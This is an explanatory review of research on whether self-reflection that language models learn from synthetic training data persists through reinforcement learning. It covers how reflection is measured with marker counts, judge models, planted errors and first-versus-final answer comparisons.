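# Does self-reflection trained into language models with synthetic data survive reinforcement learning?

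## Self-reflection, the stages of training, and the question of persistence

Self-reflection is when a language model goes back over its earlier reasoning within a single answer, then confirms it, revises it or starts again. "Reasoning models", which write out long working before answering, often do this. Developers can train the habit with synthetic data, meaning text that another model or a program wrote or rearranged, by including many doubts and corrections in it. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The standard form of RL for mathematics and code rewards the model for a correct final answer and little else. Because this reward does not directly target reflection, RL may strengthen the habit, leave it unchanged or remove it.

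Suppose a user asks how many pencils there are in 17 boxes of 24, and the model writes this (the example is invented):

> 17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the total is 398. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. The total is 340 + 68 = 408.

Researchers call the full written reasoning for one problem a trace. In this trace, "Wait" is a reflection marker, a word or phrase that usually opens a reflective passage. Immediately after it, the model detects the error by identifying 58 as wrong. It then repairs the answer by carrying the new figure through to the total.

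A model can do any of these without the others. It could write "Wait, let me check", multiply 17 by 4, get 58 again and confirm 398. It could notice that 58 must be too small, since 15 × 4 is already 60, but replace it with 66, which is also wrong. Or it could write 68 directly after 58, without a marker, and finish correctly. Corrective reflection is reflection that turns a wrong candidate answer into a right one, and writing "wait" many times doesn't prove that a model has done it. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), a theoretical paper on how RL produces self-correction, states that models trained by imitation and models trained by RL both write phrases like "Let me recheck", but only the RL-trained ones actually change their wrong answers and keep their right ones.

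### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly web pages, books and code, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. If the training text includes writers who stop and correct themselves, continuing text well sometimes includes doing the same.

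In continued pretraining, or mid-training, developers train the base model further with the same objective but on a different mix of text, typically heavier in mathematics, code and worked answers. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, reserve "midtraining" for mixes that keep some general text and "continued pretraining" for a complete switch to specialised text. They add that in practice both are usually just more next-token prediction, so the name matters little. Keeping some general text does seem to help. Their small test models did better on the specialised task, and retained more of what they had learned before, when trained on a mix than on specialised text alone.

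In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained on problems paired with example answers and learns to imitate the answers. The objective is still to make each token of the example more probable. The dataset is far smaller and narrower than a mid-training mix, sometimes containing only a few thousand examples.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion. The mid-training mix included "thinking traces" to prepare the models for later stages. The models then went through a stage of training on long documents, SFT partly on synthetic examples with long traces, preference tuning (in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers), and finally RL. The team also ran RL on the base model without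 fine-tuning it first, a procedure known as zero-RL.

Before the RL stage, every token has a target. If an example contains "Wait" at some point, training pushes the model to write "Wait" there. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model no longer sees answers from other sources and instead samples its own answers to each problem. An automatic checker then compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. Training optimises the expected reward and does not prescribe how the model reaches the answer.

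A common algorithm for this stage is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often sixteen or so, and the checker scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes every token in an above-average answer somewhat more probable and every token in a below-average answer less probable. If four answers out of sixteen are right, each right answer's advantage is three times the size of each wrong answer's disadvantage. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

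The advantage applies to the whole answer, so when two answers both end correctly, a "wait" that led to a corrected calculation gets the same credit as one that changed nothing.

Two mechanisms limit how fast the model changes. The first caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a token's probability. The second, an optional KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) omit the penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that it was meant to keep the model close to the kind of text that a learned reward model can score accurately, and that a rule-based checker does not have this limitation.

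### Where reflection was first seen, and where it was found later

The puzzle about where reflection comes from began with *DeepSeek-R1*, a report first released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward depended only on correctness and format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, and the model rechecked its own steps more often. During training, it interrupted its work on an algebra problem to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and the phrase "aha moment" became widely used.

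DeepSeek also counted occurrences of ten words that three experts had picked as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The company concluded that reflection "appeared to emerge organically" during RL.

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes ordinary words such as "but" and "however", and longer answers tend to contain more of every word. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, close to when the use of "wait" began to rise sharply. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had already seen a significant volume of reasoning traces before RL, and that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

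Other groups soon looked at base models before any RL. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a pilot study usually called Oat-Zero, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition problems each. They sampled eight answers per problem at each of ten temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are). They then searched the resulting 40,000 answers per model for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", leaving out "wait" because it doesn't necessarily signal reflection. Every model family in the study except Llama 3 produced reflective phrases.

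Much of this reflection was of little use. When the Oat-Zero team read answers from one Qwen base model, they found that some reflections confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong thought, while others spoiled a right answer or went in circles without reaching one. In a smaller Qwen model, most of the reflective phrases appeared in answers that ended wrong, but that share has to be compared with the model's overall accuracy. In a later paper, the same researchers measured that accuracy at 33% on a comparable set of problems with the same style of prompt, so most of anything the model wrote would have appeared in wrong answers.

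In the later paper, Liu and colleagues were also the first to test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. On 500 problems, the base model already showed a fair amount of self-reflection, including phrases like "wait" and even "Aha". DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

Another approach is to give the model an error and see how it responds. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 pretraining checkpoints (saved copies from successive points in training) of the OLMo-2 models on six sets of tasks. They showed each checkpoint flawed reasoning followed by "Wait," and recorded whether it still reached the right answer. The flawed reasoning either contained errors planted by another model or came from the checkpoint's own earlier failed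 attempt. Of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set, 231 had at least one recovery from planted errors and 154 had at least one recovery from the checkpoint's own errors. Recovery from planted errors became more common as pretraining went on. On one of the coding tasks, checkpoints learned to point out their own errors well before they learned to fix them, which is some evidence that detection and repair develop separately.

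"At least once" is a weak criterion, and the scoring was lenient because any correct final answer counted as reflection, even if the model had ignored the flawed reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. The prompt also supplied the "Wait,". The Essential AI result therefore shows that a base model can often recover when something prompts it to reconsider, but not that it habitually stops to reconsider unprompted.

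*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small Qwen2.5 base model reflected spontaneously in about 0.6% (roughly three) of its answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Zhu and colleagues then took traces from a fine-tuned reasoning model, cut each one off just before it reflected, and had the base model continue. The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for the fine-tuned model. Some of the increase may be imitation of style, since the borrowed text already read like the work of a model that reflects. But the base model's internal activations also differed clearly between points where reflection followed and points where it did not, so the model seems to have had some capacity for reflection that it rarely used.

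The most direct evidence about training data comes from *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the single word "wait" through the training of open models. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the word occurred about 0.04 times per thousand tokens throughout pretraining and about four times per thousand after mid-training, the stage with the deliberately added thinking traces. RL alone hardly ever introduced it. Across 18 zero-RL runs from base models that lacked the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained practically absent in 17 of the runs.

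Kou and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model rarely writes "wait" unprompted, at 0.16 times per thousand tokens. Yet checkpoints from the same family, which Essential AI tested, could often recover from an error when the prompt included "Wait,". Kou and colleagues also caution that they measured the use of a word, and that a model can reflect without writing it. Their result therefore leaves open how much of the ability to reflect RL can build without help from the data.

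### Three senses of persistence

If reflective writing comes largely from training data, a developer can add it deliberately instead of relying on RL to produce it. DeepSeek did something similar for its main model, DeepSeek-R1. It sampled traces from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and readable formatting, and had another model rewrite them, with a preference for reasoning that included reflection and verification. It then fine-tuned the base model on the results before starting RL. DeepSeek did this mostly to make the traces more pleasant to read. Developers have a stronger reason to do it when the base model, like Llama 3 and unlike Qwen, seldom reflects, because RL can only reinforce what the model already writes sometimes.

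RL can change the habit of self-reflection after it has been trained in, because RL has a different objective. Kou and colleagues found that RL multiplied the frequency of the word "wait" in some models, left it about the same in others, and eliminated it in one experiment.

Persistence means that a habit learned from training data survives RL. The word covers three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

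Persistence of the *words* means that the model keeps writing reflection markers after RL at about the same rate as before. This sense is the easiest to check, since it only requires counting the markers, so researchers report it most readily.

*Sensitivity to errors* persists if the model still stops to reflect more often after an incorrect step than after a correct one. If it stops equally often after both, it has kept only a verbal habit, even if it writes "wait" many times.

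The *effect on accuracy* persists if reflection still turns wrong candidate answers into right ones more often than it turns right ones into wrong ones, and the model still scores better than it would without reflecting.

In the pencil example, the model might multiply 17 by 4 correctly at the first attempt after RL. Accuracy would go up, but "Wait" would disappear from the trace, so a count of reflection markers would show a complete loss of self-reflection. The new trace can't show whether the model could still catch a mistake, because it no longer contains one. Testing this would require putting the wrong answer, 58, back into the trace and letting the model continue from there.

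## How researchers measure whether reflection has persisted

To show that reflection persisted, researchers have to compare a model just before RL with the same model afterwards. They do this in five main ways. They count reflection markers, have a language model label the traces, plant errors and see how the model responds, compare the model's first answer with its final one, or compare accuracy with and without reflection. Marker counts measure only wording. Planted errors test sensitivity to errors, and the last two methods test whether reflection helps. Labels can measure any of these if they are accurate.

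### Counting markers

Researchers usually count reflection markers, such as the word "wait", per 1,000 generated tokens. Dividing by length makes long and short answers comparable, but the rate still depends heavily on the sampling settings. When Kou and colleagues sampled the RL-trained Olmo 3, it wrote "wait" about 12 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. The base model stayed near 5 at both settings, so RL had multiplied the rate by about 2.5 at the higher temperature and 15 at the lower one. At the lower temperature, 29.1% of the RL-trained model's answers reached the length limit, and some of those were probably repetition loops.

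The limit on answer length also affects how often reflective words appear. When Kou and colleagues cut off a small fine-tuned Qwen model's answers at 3,072 tokens, it wrote "wait" 7.6 times per thousand tokens. When they allowed 8,192 tokens, the rate rose to 9.1. Among the answers that finished within the limit, however, the rate fell from 7.1 to 6.3.

Poorly chosen search terms can hide a real change. During RL, Olmo 3 increasingly dropped the comma after "Wait" ("Wait no", "Wait let me"). A search for the exact string "Wait," would have found roughly 4.4 occurrences per thousand tokens before RL and 4.7 after, missing nearly all of the increase in "Wait". Some models also use different words to reflect. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA fine-tuned on reasoning traces, hardly ever writes "wait" and instead opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

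Not every "wait" introduces reflection, since the word can also appear in a problem about waiting times. Human annotators judged 2 of 27 occurrences from Olmo 3 to be reflective at the pretraining stage, and 15 of 27 after mid-training.

Reflection can also happen without markers. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked models from writing the marker words and used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the answers by whether they still contained checking or reconsidering. In many settings, especially with a 7-billion-parameter model, a large share of the answers did, even though a marker count would have found no reflection in them.

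### Labels from a language-model judge

A judge model labels whether a sentence or a whole trace contains reflection. It can detect corrections that aren't marked by a word like "wait", and ignore a "wait" that involves no actual reflection. It is also practical to run on a million traces. But it can bias the comparison between two models if it makes more mistakes on one than on the other.

Kou and colleagues found a case in which a model used as a judge got the direction of change wrong. They took 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base model and a late RL checkpoint, and asked ten annotators with PhD-level training which sentences revised something earlier. The annotators settled each label by discussion, without seeing any suggested answer. According to the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the revision rate fell from 26.0% to 12.9% over RL, but according to the human labels it rose from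 1.3% to 15.9%.

Sixty sentences is a very small sample. The 95% interval around the human figure of 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%, so the true increase could be modest or very large. Nobody knows how often the annotators would have disagreed, because they didn't label independently. The audit is much better evidence that a judge can get the direction wrong than of how often Olmo 3 revises its work.

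Cohen's kappa, the usual check on a judge, would not have caught the problem. It measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The Qwen judge scored 0.64, which most people would accept. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, scored only a little higher at 0.71, but it got the trend about right (1.5% to 12.9%). Kappa pools all the sentences, so it does not show that the Qwen judge's errors were concentrated in the base model's sentences, where it marked revisions that the panel did not.

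In another audit, which covered 40 continuations, the same judge found only 26.8% of the revisions that people found. Replacing the judge with a fixed rule did not help. Kou and colleagues also wrote a program to detect when a model restated a quantity with a different value, but a larger language model confirmed only five of the 50 cases the program flagged.

### Planting an error

The injected-error test does not need a judge. For each problem, Kou and colleagues prepared a set of correct opening steps and a copy with one arithmetic error. In the pencil example, one version would contain 17 × 4 = 68 and the other 17 × 4 = 58. The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a reflection marker appeared within the next two sentences.

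The hit rate is the share of flawed openings after which the marker appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct openings after which it appears. Neither means much alone, since a model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell faint signals from noise, combines the two rates into two measures:

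> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
>
> c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is zero if the model writes the marker equally often after correct and incorrect steps, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall bias against writing the marker. It is positive if the model tends not to write the marker, negative if it writes the marker freely, and zero if it misses errors at the same rate as it raises false alarms.

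These are the results for the word "wait" in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, before and after RL applied directly to the base model:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.073 | 0.634 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.845 | −0.662 |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Before RL, d′ is −0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77, and c is −½(−0.073 − 0.845) = 0.46. After RL, d′ is 0.634 + 0.662, or about 1.30, and c is −½(0.634 − 0.662) = 0.01. (The table gives 1.29 because Kou and colleagues worked from the raw counts and applied a small correction.)

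The model became better at telling errors from correct steps and also readier to write "wait" in general. If only the readiness had changed, with d′ still at 0.77, the hit rate would have risen to about 65% and the false-alarm rate to about 35%. The actual hit rate was nine points higher than that and the false-alarm rate ten points lower, so the model was not just writing "wait" more often regardless of errors. Before the experiment, Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

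Even so, a "wait" in a trace is poor evidence of an error. Suppose one step in twenty contains an error and the rates above hold for every step. Then only about 11% of the "waits" before RL would follow an error, and about 13% after RL, because correct steps are so much more common.

Kou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted any reflection marker rather than "wait" alone. Sensitivity to errors (d′) rose from 0.57 to 1.09, and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24. RL made less difference to the Olmo 3 Think models, which had already gone through SFT and preference tuning. Their d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one. On this measure, sensitivity to errors survived RL in all three cases, but it clearly grew only where RL started from the base model.

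The test covers only planted arithmetic errors. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to notice, and Essential AI's checkpoints recovered from their own errors less often than from planted ones. The test also checks only for a marker in the next two sentences, so it can't show whether the model fixed the answer, and a model that silently corrects 58 to 68 scores a miss even though that is what a user would want. Each Olmo 3 result comes from a single training run. The 95% interval for the final d′ of "wait", 1.16 to 1.44, reflects only the sampling of problems and answers, so a second training run could fall outside it.

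### Comparing the first answer with the last

Researchers can check whether reflection corrected a mistake by comparing the answers a model gives along the way. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) used a language model to find every line of a trace that contained a candidate answer, and counted everything after the first candidate as reflection. Finding candidates is easier than judging reflection, because the language model only has to recognise an answer to the problem. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 extracted candidates. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

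Kang and colleagues applied this to eight reasoning models on five sets of competition-style mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces per model. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer as it was, whether right or wrong. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones, while reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

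The researchers also compared two models before and after RL. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. RL improved the models' first answers but barely changed how much reflection contributed.

A model that gets more first answers right has fewer left to correct, so measuring reflection by the accuracy it adds can make it look weaker than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 first answers right before RL and corrects 4 of the other 20. After RL, it gets 90 right and corrects 2 of the other 10. Reflection now adds two points instead of four, but the model still corrects a fifth of its wrong first answers. The 10 problems it now gets wrong at first are probably harder on average than the original 20, so even a fall in that fraction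 would not prove that the model had become worse at correcting its mistakes.

The method also misses any correction the model makes before giving a complete answer. If the model in the pencil example noticed that 17 × 4 was not 58 before adding up the total, its first candidate answer would be 408, and the method would record no correction.

### Accuracy with and without reflection

The simplest way to test whether reflection helps is to compare the accuracy of answers with and without it. This comparison is easy to misread, because models tend to reflect more on problems they would get wrong anyway.

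In the largest study of this kind, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces from checkpoints during training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid. They counted a trace as containing a shift only if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a material revision, such as a change of method or the rejection of an earlier idea. A program searched for the cues, and GPT-4o then decided whether a revision had taken place. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. On MATH-500, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators at a kappa of 0.79.

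Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces and did not become more common as training went on. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for answers without one. This pooled comparison is badly distorted because more than four-fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

On MATH-500, the same model was right in 14.4% of answers with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Much of this gap comes from the difficulty of the problems, since it shrank from about 18 points to about 8 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared answers to the same problem. A model is presumably more likely to change course in an attempt that is already going badly, so the remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm. For these models, the study does rule out spontaneous shifts as a major source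 of correct answers at any stage of training. Only 1.79% of samples met a stricter definition of an "Aha!" moment, which also required earlier checkpoints to have failed on the problem and the answers with a shift to do better than the average.

This study offers limited evidence about persistence because D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did not first train their models to reflect, so RL had no trained-in habit to preserve or erase. The prompt for mathematics capped answers at 750 tokens, which leaves little room to reconsider, and told the model to try again if it spotted an error. DeepSeek-R1 solved only about half of MATH-500 in their tests, although the best models score above 95%. They found shifts in at most 0.25% of its answers in one analysis and about 5% in another. Both figures are low for a model known for frequently rechecking its work, so the detector or the set-up probably missed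 many shifts.

An experiment that adds or removes reflection gives better evidence of its effect. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran every problem a second time with a cue to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Some of that gain may come simply from having a second attempt. Kang and colleagues removed the reflection that follows the first candidate answer by stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found that answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens.

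### Decorative reflection

Researchers can also test a single reasoning step. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a step decorative if it has almost no influence on the model's answer. To measure this, they slightly change the numbers in the step, cut the trace off there, add the words "The final result is" and see how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The "True-Thinking Score" is the average size of the two changes in confidence.

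Suppose, with invented numbers, that the step is a check that 17 × 4 = 68. With the earlier working intact, the model's confidence in 408 might be 0.97 with the correct check and 0.96 with an altered one, a difference of 0.01. With the earlier working corrupted, it might be 0.70 with the correct check and 0.20 with the altered one, a difference of 0.50. The score would be the average of the two differences, 0.255. Testing with corrupted working matters a great deal for reflection, because a check that confirms a correct answer changes nothing when the earlier working is right and becomes useful only when it is wrong.

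Zhao and colleagues classed a step as decorative if it scored 0.005 or below. More than 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on the MATH benchmark were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In some cases the model wrote a correct check and then gave a wrong answer based on the corrupted steps before it. When the researchers adjusted the model's internal activations during the check, it answered correctly in up to about 51% of such cases.

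A trace of this kind would pass a marker count and would probably satisfy a judge, because it contains a correct check. It fails only when someone tests whether the answer depends on that check. The score is rough, though, because computing it forces the model to answer immediately, when it might otherwise have used the check a few lines later. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a probe rather than a definitive test.

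### The minimum a persistence claim should report

A researcher who claims that reflection survived RL should report at least the following, for the model immediately before RL and for the same model afterwards:

- the rate of reflection markers in all their spellings, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit both times, and with a separate figure for answers that finished;
- the hit rate and false-alarm rate on matched openings with and without an error, and how often the model went on to reach the right answer;
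- the accuracy of first and final answers, with the number of answers that went from wrong to right, the number that went from right to wrong, and the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected.

If a judge model supplied any of the labels, researchers should have people check a sample of its labels from both checkpoints and report the judge's error rate for each. They should also state how many training runs the result is based on.

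## What imitating reflective text teaches a model before RL

Before RL, a model learns to reflect by predicting the next token of text that contains reflection. This reliably teaches the wording. Kou and colleagues examined 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. None of the base models used the word "wait", but 13 of the fine-tuned models did. Learning to notice and fix errors is harder, and how well a model learns this depends on its ability and how long it trains.

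### The training objective

Mid-training and SFT both minimise the negative log-likelihood of the training text:

> loss = −[log p(first token) + log p(second token) + … + log p(last token)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next, given everything before it. A token the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, and one it gives a 1% chance adds 4.6. The loss has no separate term for whether the model chose the right moment to check its work.

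Every token carries the same weight in this sum. *VCORE* (2025), a paper on alternatives to equal weighting, calls it a natural default because it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that training is meant to follow. But some tokens in a trace matter much more than others. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces single tokens, checks whether the answer is still right, and finds that only a small fraction of tokens are decisive. In one example, the answer stays right when "calculate" is changed to "determine", but not when "consider" is changed to "break".

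Equal weights also don't produce equal corrections. As Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, the upward push on a token's score is 1 − p, so training pushes hardest on the tokens that the model finds least likely. Suppose that a model with good arithmetic trains on the trace from the pencil example, and that each number is one token. With invented probabilities, the pushes might be:

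| Token in the trace | Model's probability before training | Upward push |
|---|---|---|
| 58 (the mistake) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 68 (the correction) | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Training most increases the probability of the marker and of the mistake itself. It increases the probability of the correct product only a little, because the model could already predict it. Standard SFT includes the mistake in the loss, but developers can exclude it.

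If another trace gets 68 straight away and continues "Wait, let me check", training on it pushes the model towards "Wait" about as strongly as before, although there is nothing to correct. To learn when "Wait" is warranted, the model has to connect the word with the difference between 58 and 68, which requires working out 17 × 4 before writing it.

The loss gives the model only a small incentive to do this. Imagine 1,000 calculation steps in the training traces, 50 of them wrong, with "Wait" following 40 of the wrong steps and 95 of the right ones. Consider only the part of the loss that depends on whether "Wait" comes next:

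- A model that gives "Wait" a 0.1% chance after every step has an average loss of 0.93 per step.
- If it learns the overall frequency and gives "Wait" a 13.5% chance after every step, the loss falls to 0.40.
- If it also learns to tell the steps apart, and gives "Wait" an 80% chance after wrong steps and 10% after right ones, the loss falls to 0.33.

About 90% of the improvement comes from learning how often to write the word. The remaining 0.06, which comes from learning when to write it, is spread over a step of perhaps 30 tokens, so a model with many other things to learn from the same text may learn the timing late or never.

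Still, the timing of reflection does affect the loss, and a capable model with enough data can partly learn when to reflect. The Olmo 3 base model, trained only on next-token prediction, already wrote "wait" more often after planted errors than after correct steps. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), overstates the effect when it says that training on long traces "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". The loss falls whenever predictions improve, whether or not the model has learned such structures.

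The survey also lists exposure bias among the limits of SFT. During training, the model continues text from the dataset, but in use it continues its own output. In the pencil example, it learns to respond to a 58 that someone else wrote. Its own mistakes may differ in kind, and each follows reasoning to which the model assigned high probability.

### Sources of reflective text

The most common source of reflective training text is a stronger model. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 solves a large set of problems, and a program keeps the reasoning traces that end in the right answer. These traces contain real corrections, but of the stronger model's errors rather than those of the model being trained.

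Developers can also rearrange a model's own attempts, such as by placing a failed attempt before a successful one. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), which studies models acting in software environments, restores the environment to the point where an attempt went wrong and lets the model continue with a hint. It then deletes the hint from the stored example, so the model trains on recovering without help. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses the model's own mistakes, starting from 3,000 difficult mathematics problems, and *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) uses critiques the model wrote.

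Linearised search starts from a conventional program that solves a puzzle by trying options and abandoning those that fail. A script writes out the whole search as text, including the dead ends. The program turns back only when a branch has failed under the program's rules, so every backtrack in the text is correctly timed. The method works only for problems that a program can search.

Finally, a language model can rewrite ordinary documents, such as web pages that explain a calculation, to include checks and second thoughts. This can produce enough text for mid-training. If the original document was correct, though, the added checks won't catch any errors unless the rewriting model also inserts some.

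### Whether examples of correction teach correction

In *First Try Matters* (October 2025), Kang and colleagues classified each reflection by the candidate answers immediately before and after it. They called a reflection confirming if the answer stayed the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer became right. A reflection that changed a right answer to a wrong one, or one wrong answer to another, was neither.

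They then collected about 6,000 mathematics problems for which Qwen3-8B had produced both a trace with at least one corrective reflection and a trace whose reflections all confirmed a right answer. They built five datasets from the same problems, using the corrective trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset. They measured accuracy and the correction rate, which is how often a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one.

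| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama: correction rate | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: correction rate | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Models corrected their own answers about as often whether none or all of their training traces showed a wrong answer being corrected. Accuracy also varied little, with a gap of 1.7 points between the best and worst datasets for each model. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* cites the similar correction rates as support for its theory that imitation undertrains the decision to revise.

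However, the datasets differed less than the percentages suggest. A trace counted as corrective if it had at least one corrective reflection, even if the rest were confirmations. The confirming traces may also contain corrections made before the first complete answer, which this method doesn't count. Kang and colleagues' result shows that the share of corrective traces made no difference. But because they don't give the correction rate before fine-tuning, it doesn't show whether training on long traces raised that rate.

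In a separate experiment, they varied the amount of reflection. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, and made six datasets by cutting the traces off at the first through sixth candidate answers. The model that had written each trace then finished it from the cutoff. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection, which had longer traces, covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the one with the least.

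The extra reflection in the training data helped even though it left room for only half as many problems. With the Qwen3-8B traces, models trained on the most reflection were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the least, averaged over Llama and Qwen. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and reflection after the first answer for only 0.3, although that reflection used about 5,600 more tokens per problem.

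With the DeepSeek-R1 traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers and 1.15 from reflection. Reflection's share was about 30%, compared with 7% for the Qwen3-8B traces. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflective data mainly improves the first answer. Both results support this, but the DeepSeek-R1 result suggests that imitation can also make later reflection somewhat more useful.

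Kang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that first answers improve because a trace with many reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem. Whatever the cause, training on reflective text can make a model more accurate without making it better at correcting itself. A rise in accuracy after SFT is therefore poor evidence that the model has a reflective skill for RL to preserve.

### Small and weak models

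Small models can pick up the wording of reflection well before they show any benefit. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. They detected reflection with a judge model and a search for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", but not "wait". After training on only 8,000 traces, the Qwen2.5 models reflected in about 75% of their answers, up from below 5%.

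Accuracy fell at the same time. Gemma-3-1B dropped to about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 50% to 45%. More traces helped, and larger models needed far fewer of them to recover. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its starting point after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one was slightly above its own after 32,000. The two models that fared worst never recovered, even with all 220,000 traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B went from 14% to 11%, and Gemma-3-1B from 24% to 15%.

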